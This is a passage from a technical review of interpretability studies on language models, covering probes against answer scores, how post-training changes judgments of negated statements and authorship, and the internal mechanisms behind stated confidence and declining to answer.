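Here H is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F is the share of false statements that it calls true. If a model calls 10% of each kind true, its criterion is 1.28, a clear preference for "False", and its answers do not distinguish true statements from false ones. Its scores might still distinguish them, because each answer depends only on whether the score is above or below zero.

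This is the basis of a simple explanation for many gaps between probes and answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. The model answered "Yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But its answer scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, not far below a probe's 0.964.

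The scores were mostly in the right order but far too high. On average they were 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and even the lowest was positive. Villuri and colleagues used 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data to estimate a single number to subtract from every score, then tested it on the remaining structure. They repeated this for each structure, and the subtraction raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average score moved to almost exactly zero, accuracy rose to 82%, and the AUROC hardly changed.

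A change of threshold may therefore explain some cases in which a model seems to hide knowledge. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than that of the answer scores, so the activations held little information that the output probabilities lacked. The probe also picked up more than logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves.

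Post-training does not appear to cause the shifted threshold. The Qwen3-0.6B base model's scores were already 2.6 standard deviations too high, while the 4B base model's scores were almost centred. Villuri and colleagues could not tell whether post-training made the shift worse in the smaller model, because the base and post-trained versions worked best with different prompt formats.

A shifted threshold can't explain why false statements score higher than true ones. If a true statement scores −2 and a false one −3, the model calls both false. Adding 2.5 to each score gives 0.5 and −0.5, which makes both answers correct. But if the true statement scores −3 and the false one −2, adding 2.5 makes both answers wrong. Adding the same constant to every score never changes which of two statements scores higher, so it can't change the AUROC or d′, and a d′ clearly below zero must have another explanation.

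When Villuri and colleagues replaced "Yes" and "No" with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the AUROC of Qwen3-4B fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The scores still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse. The researchers acknowledge that no correction to the threshold can fix this.

### Negated statements

Laubrock tested a more ordinary question with 748 pairs of negated statements, one true and one false, about which country a city is not in. Laubrock gave the base and post-trained versions the same plain prompt, so differences in format could not affect the comparison. The probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. The table shows d′, which can be at most 4.54 with this many pairs.

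| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

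With a criterion of 3.0, the Apertus base model called nearly everything false, as expected from a shifted threshold. But its d′ was also negative, so moving the threshold would not have made it good at telling true statements from false ones.

OLMo 2 also classified nearly everything as false before post-training, with a criterion of 2.6, but its scores were at least in roughly the right order. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would have given about 66% accuracy before post-training and about 95% after SFT. A better threshold alone could therefore have achieved only part of the improvement.

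The Gemma results are less certain because the base models gave only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to "True" and "False" combined. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the statements perfectly, so post-training could not improve their performance. Laubrock suggests that their pretraining data included instruction-like text, as OLMo 3's midtraining data did.

To see what the weaker base models might be responding to, Laubrock trained a probe on the affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. The probe tended to score false negated statements as truer than true ones in the OLMo 2 base model (d′ of −1.28) and the Apertus base model (−1.43). It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which makes "Paris is not in France" look true. It remains untested whether the models' answers followed the same signal from one statement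 to the next.

After SFT, the equivalent probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. The truth of these statements was recoverable before SFT too, but SFT changed how the activations at the last position were arranged. In the terms of Bürger and colleagues, the general truth direction, which affirmative and negated statements share, seems to have grown relative to the direction that reverses under negation.

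Post-training improved answers much less on affirmative statements about diverse facts. For OLMo 2, it raised the d′ of the answers from 1.79 to 1.84, compared with 2.15 for a probe on the base model. Most of the models were limited by which facts they knew, so a better readout had little unused information to draw on. The negated statements used easy facts but required the model to combine them with "not", and several base models' answers did not reflect this combination.

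### Locating the change

Laubrock used two kinds of intervention to find where in the model SFT produced the improvement. One of them, model stitching, joins the first few layers of one version of a model to the remaining layers of the other. Both versions have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, so activations from one can usually pass directly into the other. If a stitched model judges the way the SFT model does, the layers from the SFT model are enough to produce the improvement.

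For Apertus, Laubrock combined layers from the base and SFT models and tested the stitched models on 300 pairs of negated statements, where the highest possible d′ is 4.15. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ was still 4.15, but it fell to 1.33 with the first 12 layers from the base model and to −0.94 with the first 16. In the opposite arrangement, taking only the first 12 layers from the SFT model was enough to reach 4.15. The improvement therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 and partly on earlier ones. Stitching gave a similar result for OLMo 2.

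This rules out the idea that post-training changes only the last layers, where the model chooses its words. It does not show where in the prompt the change occurs, so Laubrock used activation patching between the two versions. Both versions process the same prompt, and the experimenter replaces one version's activations at selected positions in one layer with the other's. Stitching does the same at every position at once.

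The prompt contained the question, then the statement, then the instruction "Answer with one word (True or False)" and the cue "Answer:". In Apertus, copying the SFT model's activations at the positions after the statement into the base model transferred 96% of the improvement at layer 10, while copying the activations at the statement itself never transferred more than 23%. Most of the change was therefore in how the model took in and used the statement at later positions, as expected if the readout changed.

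OLMo 2 was different. The table shows the share of the improvement in d′ that Laubrock could transfer to the base model by replacing activations at one layer, either at the statement or after it.

| Layer | At the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Replacing the base model's layer-12 representation of the statement with the SFT model's corrected most of the base model's wrong answers. The base model still did the rest of the computation, so its later layers could use a better representation. By layer 16, the relevant information had moved to the positions after the statement.

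The question came before the statement in this experiment, so OLMo 2 might have learned to process the statement differently only when asked about its truth. Laubrock repeated the experiment with the statement first, so that the activations at the statement could not depend on the question. They still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements in general, which a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis would not predict.

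The two Gemma models fell between these cases, and the evidence for them is weaker because of their low answer probabilities. Inserting the post-trained model's representation of the statement into the base model transferred at most 45% of the improvement in the 12-billion-parameter model and 19% in the smaller one. But in the smaller model, the reverse exchange removed nearly all of the post-trained model's d′, which fell from 3.42 to 0.09. In the larger model, the representation of the instruction and question before the statement also carried 90% of the improvement at layer 16 of 48.

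These transfers into base models succeeded, but Du and colleagues found that activations from post-trained models often have no effect in base models. The models and the size of the intervention both differed. Du and colleagues replaced one activation at a time, whereas Laubrock replaced all the activations in a section of the prompt, which leaves fewer of the base model's own activations to conflict with the new ones.

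A successful patch shows where the difference between the two versions is present at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. By layer 16, for example, the positions after the statement have already taken in information from it through 16 layers of attention, so replacing their activations transfers that information too. Laubrock notes that replacing the statement's activations at all the lower layers together could distinguish between the possible sources of the difference, but did not run that experiment.

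### Judging who wrote a text

Post-training made models' answers worse when they judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock used German chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-generated counterparts. Averaged over the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of this size would lower a model's AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The average fall was 0.29 when two further wordings of the prompt were included.

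Individual results differed widely from the average. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, while OLMo 2's rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on chat messages. Many results also depended on the wording of the prompt, and d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. In Apertus and OLMo 2, the decline on textbook summaries happened during SFT, with almost no further decline in later stages. This is further evidence that preference training and reinforcement learning don't cause every harmful effect of post-training.

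Probes easily found the information needed for the judgment, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the probes show that the models represented ordinary differences in style but don't show a special ability to recognize AI writing.

Several models ranked the texts backwards, which again rules out a shifted threshold as the whole explanation. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it usually gave human texts the higher score for "AI". On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but those features were more common in the students' messages because the AI systems had been told to imitate a casual group chat. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned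 an outdated stereotype of formal AI prose, but could not test this directly.

A model can have a negative d′ here without identifying AI texts internally and then reporting the opposite. A probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages backwards in the Gemma and Qwen models, because the features that mark AI writing in one genre can mark human writing in another. A model that applied the same rule to all texts could therefore be right about news and wrong about chats. Negated statements are a cleaner example, since "not" has the same meaning in each.

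The same prompts also revealed a change in how models used background information. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal judge who took these figures as the only change, the odds of "AI" would go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a sixteenfold increase. In logarithms, the shift is

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, which multiplies the odds by between 1.2 and 4. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, which multiplies the odds by between 39 and more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3, hardly changed.

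Some of this increase came from a general rise in confidence. The post-trained models' scores varied much more between texts, so their probabilities were more extreme whatever the evidence. Relative to that variation, the stated share's influence still rose in five of the six models, but by much less. When the order of the percentages was reversed, OLMo 2 no longer showed a relative increase. The evidence that post-training made models give too much weight to base rates is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made their probabilities more extreme.

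Laubrock used the textbook summaries to look for the source of the authorship decline in Apertus and OLMo 2. Stitching suggested that the source was in earlier layers than it had been for negation. Putting the first 8 base layers of Apertus under the later SFT layers raised d′ to 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. Putting the first 8 SFT layers under the later base layers lowered it to −0.50. Both results fall outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself affected d′, and the exact layers are uncertain.

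Patching showed more clearly which positions carried the decline. From layer 14 onward, swapping the activations of the text itself had no effect in either model, while swapping those at the positions after it transferred most or all of the decline. At lower layers, swapping the text's activations transferred part of the decline in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. So OLMo 2's representation of these texts stayed largely the same, although its representation of negated statements had changed.

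Probe results fit that description. A probe trained on the text positions in one version of a model worked almost as well in the other. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, moving a probe to the other version lowered d′ by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. This helps explain why Du and colleagues, who took their truth directions from the end of the statement, found them so similar.

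The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore right about much of what these models represented before they read the question, but wrong if it means that post-training affects only format or the final layers. Post-training changed how the models used the text when answering, sometimes through early layers, and for negation it also changed how they represented the statement. All this evidence comes from small models, and Laubrock located the change in only two of them for authorship and four for negation.

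### Training the readout in either direction

The training data may explain why post-training improved one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false among the roughly 939,000 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data. A sample of the data for Apertus suggested a similar number. Neither search found a request to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that post-training improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgment. But the searches can't show which examples mattered, because practice in mathematics or in reading instructions closely might also have taught the models to handle "not".

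A third judgment, whether hotel reviews were genuine, fits this pattern less well. The base models mostly treated positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones. Post-training largely removed this bias in five of the six models, but it did not consistently improve the judgments. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.45 to 0.08 in Gemma 3 4B but rose from 0.06 to 0.50 in Qwen3 8B. All the models remained far worse than probes, whose d′ was between 2.5 and 3.0.

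Laubrock therefore tested the effect of training data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on different datasets. Every condition used the same 20,000 ordinary SFT conversations. One added nothing else, while others added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. The table shows the average d′ over three training runs, with the official SFT version of OLMo 2 for comparison.

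| Texts judged | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels | Official SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Correct labels greatly improved the judgments of newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though different AI models had written these texts. Adding the same number of judgments about a text's topic had little effect on the three test collections, so general practice at judging does not explain the improvement. On the chat messages, however, the model did worse with correctly labelled examples than with random labels, and worse than chance.

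The model failed on chats even though it still represented the information that distinguished AI-written messages. A probe identified these messages about as well in the trained model as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. Training on correct labels had thus widened the gap between what the model represented and how it answered on chats, a kind of text that the training did not cover.

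Laubrock suggests that the model learned to answer from features that distinguish human from AI news, then applied them to chats, where they are associated with the opposite label. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news and applied it to each chat message. If the explanation is right, messages that the probe rates as more like AI-written news should get higher "AI" scores from the fine-tuned model. The correlation was 0.68 after fine-tuning with correct labels and 0.04 after fine-tuning with random ones. Classifiers based on word and character frequencies correlated less closely with the fine-tuned model, at 0.32 and 0.43. This suggests that fine-tuning connected the answer to features that the base model already represented.

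The experiment shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout, but it does not explain why official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at judging newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Every condition used the same 20,000 conversations from the official data, but training on them alone left these judgments close to the base model's. They were only about 2% of that data, and Laubrock trained a small set of added weights, whereas official SFT updated the whole model. Training on more of the official data, or leaving out parts such as conversations about AI, might identify the cause.

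Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests on the same texts, because the students have not yet been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The results also come from a single-author preprint. The results for negated statements are easier to check, because the statements are public and Laubrock has released code that reruns the main analyses.

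## How does a model set its answer probabilities and its stated confidence?

A model computes its answer probabilities whenever it chooses a token. Its stated confidence is text, so the model has to turn some internal estimate into a word or number, and that word or number can be inaccurate even when the estimate is good. Researchers have traced parts of both computations, but few of them compared base and post-trained models.

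### Setting the spread of the output

At each position, the model turns its final activation into one number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

If two tokens have logits of 3 and 1 and every other token has negligible probability, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, so the same token is still the most likely but the model is less confident in it. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 has the same effect.

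Some models have neurons in their last layer that rescale the logits in this way. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a distribution is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activation, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Entropy neurons add unusually large patterns that have almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional activation space barely affect any logit, and the patterns that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely along those directions.

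They affect the output through the final normalization, which divides the activation by its standard deviation before the model computes the logits. Adding a large amount along one of the unused directions raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the activation, including the parts that determine the logits.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while preventing the normalization from adjusting. Preventing the adjustment made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect on loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, so these neurons act largely through the normalization.

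Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, so pretraining alone can produce these neurons. When a passage starts to repeat an earlier sequence, for example, the model gives a high probability to the repetition continuing, and entropy neurons lower that probability. This reduces the log loss if the repetition stops. A second group, token frequency neurons, moves the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. Those frequencies are a sensible default when the context offers little guidance.

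Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain why models become overconfident after post-training. They compared five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the smallest direct effect on the logits. At least eight of the ten neurons were the same in both models of each pair, and their weights had hardly changed.

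Du and colleagues' comparison rules out a large change in the entropy neurons' output weights, but not a change in how active the neurons are. A neuron's influence depends on both, and earlier layers determine its activity. Post-training could raise the model's confidence by making an entropy neuron less active, without changing its output weights. Du and colleagues did not measure activity or switch the neurons off, as Stolfo and colleagues had done.

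### Evaluating an answer before being asked

When a model is asked for its confidence, it might evaluate its answer only then, or it might retrieve an evaluation it has already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these possibilities just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They tested the two possibilities mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

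Gemma first answered trivia questions, usually in a few tokens. A second prompt contained the question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and instructions for choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token began its rating. The ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The line break after the answer is the important position. Because attention cannot use later tokens, the activation there can't depend on the request for a rating. If it already contains a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed that signal before reading the request. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with four interventions, each at one position and one layer at a time:

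- **Steering:** They added or subtracted the difference between average activations for high and low ratings.
- **Patching:** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced high ratings to the lowest category, and then restored one original activation.
- **Noising:** They left the answer intact and replaced one activation with an average over high and low ratings.
- **Swapping:** They replaced one activation with the matching one from a different question.

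| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifted ratings, most at layers 21–25 | Shifted ratings, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partly restored ratings, most at layer 25 | Almost fully restored ratings, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Noising | Partly disrupted ratings, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupted ratings, after layer 30 | No effect |
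| Swapping | Moved ratings towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers | No effect |

The almost complete recovery at the colon is unsurprising because the model produces the rating directly from the colon's last activation. The order of the layers is more informative, since the line break affected the rating at earlier layers than the colon did. One would expect this if the model stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it later.

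Swapping activations between questions also shows that the line break stores information about confidence that carries over to unrelated questions, not only the content of the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave a high-confidence question the activation from a low-confidence one, the confidence rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had much less effect.

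### Following the signal to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between chosen positions to see how the signal travels. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating's first token in only about 10% of cases. As a control, they blocked attention to the token after the line break, which had the same effect. The colon therefore doesn't need to attend to the question and answer.

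Stopping the colon from attending to the line break also had no effect at first. More than a hundred tokens of instructions separated the two positions, and any of them could have passed the signal along. Kumaran and colleagues shortened the prompt to just a request for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the same connection then changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. So the signal passed from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

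Even in the short prompt, most ratings stayed the same when this route was blocked. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one. The experiments also don't rule out some evaluation after the request, because the model could assess the answer at tokens within the instructions and pass the result to the colon.

The prompt may also have encouraged the early evaluation. It began by telling Gemma to expect a question and an answer Gemma had given before. This did not mention confidence, but it could have suggested that some judgment of the answer would follow. The evidence that models store an evaluation before they are asked for a rating is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so whenever they answer a question.

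The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B, although steering had weaker effects there. The third model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters and reasons before it answers. Patching, swapping and probes again indicated that the line break carried information about confidence, but noising it had little effect. The reasoning also carried this information, so the model could make up for losing it at one position.

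### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model stores only the probability it gave to its answer. They used six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average log probability, to predict Gemma's ratings. Together, the summaries explained only 10% of the variance (a correlation of 0.32). Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

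Interventions at the position just before the answer are consistent with this. Steering, patching and noising the activation there did not affect the rating, even though that activation directly produces the answer's first token. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from the process that generates the answer.

The stated confidence may still depend on other information in the output probabilities. The six summaries all concern one wording of the answer, and the model may also be likely to give the same answer in other words. Kumaran and colleagues did not include the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, which might have explained more of the ratings.

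The additional information didn't make the ratings more accurate either. The average log probability of the answer's tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. The stored evaluation may also contain errors. People have a similar problem when they become more confident in an option because they chose it.

A model can also evaluate its answers well but report that evaluation badly. Suppose its internal score is low for a doubtful answer and high for a reliable one, but it writes 90% for the first and 95% for the second. The order is right, but the calibration is poor. If it writes 95% for both, its stated confidence no longer distinguishes them. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the post-trained Gemma 3 4B came close to this second case, stating near-maximum confidence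 for 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its activations reached between 0.62 and 0.84.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

One reason models report their confidence poorly could be that they represent their chance of being right differently from the confidence they will state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both representations in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, mostly base versions. One prompt asked a model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. Another asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The model therefore had not yet produced an answer when it gave its rating, unlike in the work by Kumaran and colleagues.

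Miao and Ungar measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were right. In the Qwen2.5 7B base model, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with this share. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04).

That number is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions among several thousand dimensions are also almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test, in which they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy from the activations. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed ten directions for stated confidence, an accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its explanatory power. The two kinds of information were therefore largely separate, although the loss of up to 28% may reflect some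 overlap.

They also report that asking for a rating and a solution in the same prompt made the two directions opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything. The model's reasoning therefore cannot have changed those activations, though the request for a solution may have.

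Miao and Ungar next steered the stated confidence. They used eleven versions of the rating prompt, some encouraging caution and others confidence, and compared activations for high and low ratings of the same question, so the resulting vector could not be explained just by the question's difficulty. In the Llama base model, steering moved the average rating on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

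The vectors from the base models also changed the confidence that the post-trained versions stated. In Llama, they moved the average rating from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%, and in Qwen from 88% down to 39% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that overconfident post-trained models retain a good internal estimate but fail to report it. However, the experiment tested only whether the vectors change the reported number. They could still do so even if post-training had made the model's estimate of its own accuracy worse.

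They then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, the probe predicted the model's chance of success, and they steered the model's stated confidence towards that prediction, with a strength chosen for that problem. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare average ratings with average accuracy over 50 samples per question, so they are not directly comparable with most other ECE figures.

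The improvement shows that the activations contain a usable estimate and that steering can make the model state it. The model did not learn to use this estimate on its own, because the probe read it and the experimenters supplied the right amount of steering.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that produce excessive confidence. They had the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they copied the conversation, replaced the wrong answer with the correct one, and compared the two versions.

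They measured the model's confidence before it wrote a number by subtracting the average logit of six low ratings (from 0 to 30) from the average logit of six high ones (from 70 to 99). Changes in this score correlated well with changes in the ratings (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama). They then kept the cases where the model had been confident in its wrong answer and the score fell sharply when they inserted the correct one.

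The researchers then looked for the connections inside the model that contributed to this fall. They scored each connection by multiplying the difference in its signal between the two conversations by how sensitive the confidence score was to that signal. They averaged the sensitivity over several steps between the two conversations, because a component that is already fully active can look unimportant at any single step.

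The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, reproduced most of the difference on their own. Removing them reduced the original confidence score by 74–79% on the two datasets used for this test. In Qwen, the most important components were mostly MLP blocks (which process each position separately) in the last third of the layers. In Llama, they also included two attention heads (which move information between positions) near the middle layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components were the same on all three datasets.

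Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components at the position where the model was about to state its confidence. One method replaced the components' outputs with their averages from conversations with the inserted answers. The other steered the outputs away from overconfidence by subtracting part of the average difference between the two kinds of conversation. The table shows ECE on all questions, including those the models answered correctly. PopQA and NQOpen ask for short factual answers. The last column uses the steering strength that worked best for each row, which makes steering look slightly better than it would on new data.

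| Model and dataset | Before | Outputs replaced | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Steering greatly reduced overconfidence on PopQA and NQOpen but helped less on MMLU. It also worked in a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where the ECE on PopQA dropped from 0.647 to 0.068 and the ECE on NQOpen from 0.626 to 0.109.

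Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering confidence overall. The smaller Qwen model answered about 20% of the NQOpen questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.2 would have given a Brier score of about 0.16, and the best steering achieved 0.159. On MMLU, where the model was right 62.5% of the time, the best steering gave 0.263, which is worse than the 0.234 for a constant confidence of 0.625. Steering brought confidences closer to the model's overall accuracy, but they were of little use for judging which answers to trust.

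A control experiment on Qwen explains why the components might have this limitation. Qwen had answered "architect" to the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and in other versions with "political leader", "priest" or "board game". They repeated this for other questions and measured the average change in the confidence score.

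| Inserted answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 |

The score fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was correct, wrong or absurd. The components therefore responded to whether the answer was the model's original one, and hardly at all to whether it was true. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found cannot explain this, because every answer appeared in the assistant's message. Kumaran (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a task in which models could abstain.

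This result is limited in scope because Zhao and colleagues searched only cases in which the correct answer had lowered the model's confidence. A separate search of cases in which it had raised confidence found ten entirely different top components. The main search may therefore have missed other components that respond to correctness. This would also fit the results of Miao and Ungar, whose probes found information about accuracy that the stated confidence did not reflect.

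### The role of post-training

Of the studies of stated confidence, only Miao and Ungar's connects base and post-trained models, by moving steering vectors from one to the other. Kumaran and colleagues varied the prompt, the dataset and the model, but did not compare a model before and after post-training. Zhao and colleagues tested only post-trained models and suggested comparing training stages as a next step.

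We can therefore only infer that post-training creates or strengthens the components that raise stated confidence. The inference is reasonable, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made stated confidence worse even with the same plain prompt. But the base models' stated confidence was already poor, so pretraining must be part of the cause.

Researchers could locate the change by patching between versions of a model, as Laubrock did for true-or-false judgments. They could give both versions the same question and answer, then copy activations from the post-trained model into the base model. If copying the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence, post-training would have changed the evaluation that the model stores. If the stated confidence rose only when they copied the activations at the final colon, post-training would have changed how the model turns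 that evaluation into a number.

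## How does a model decide to say that it does not know?

A model's choice to answer or decline is a report of confidence with only two values. Base models seldom say that they don't know, so post-training has to teach them to decline and to connect declining to an internal signal that differs between questions they can answer and questions they can't. Without such a signal, a model could only learn which kinds of question were declined in its training examples. Grading answers only as right or wrong works against this training because it never rewards declining.

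### Recognizing a name

One possible signal is whether the model recognizes the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into recurring parts. It learns a long list of directions, many more than there are numbers in an activation, and approximates each activation x as

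x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a measures how strongly its direction is present. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty for each nonzero a, so only a few directions are active at each token. Researchers call these directions features, and can often tell what one represents by reading the passages that activate it. Unlike most truth probes, an autoencoder can be trained without labels.

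Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 base models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

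The selected features scored well on all four types of subject, and the best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers next asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which it already declined to answer. When they added the direction for unknown names to its activations, it declined almost all of them. Adding the direction for known names made it decline slightly less often and led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. When they instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the direction for unknown names, it declined far less often.

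This is good evidence that post-training reused a signal from pretraining. The autoencoder was trained on the base model's activations, and the researchers chose its features based on which facts the base model knew, without considering when the chat model declined to answer. If post-training had built an entirely new signal, removing the old direction should have made little difference. The removal is stronger evidence than the steering, because the steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and a change that large can have effects that would not occur normally. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

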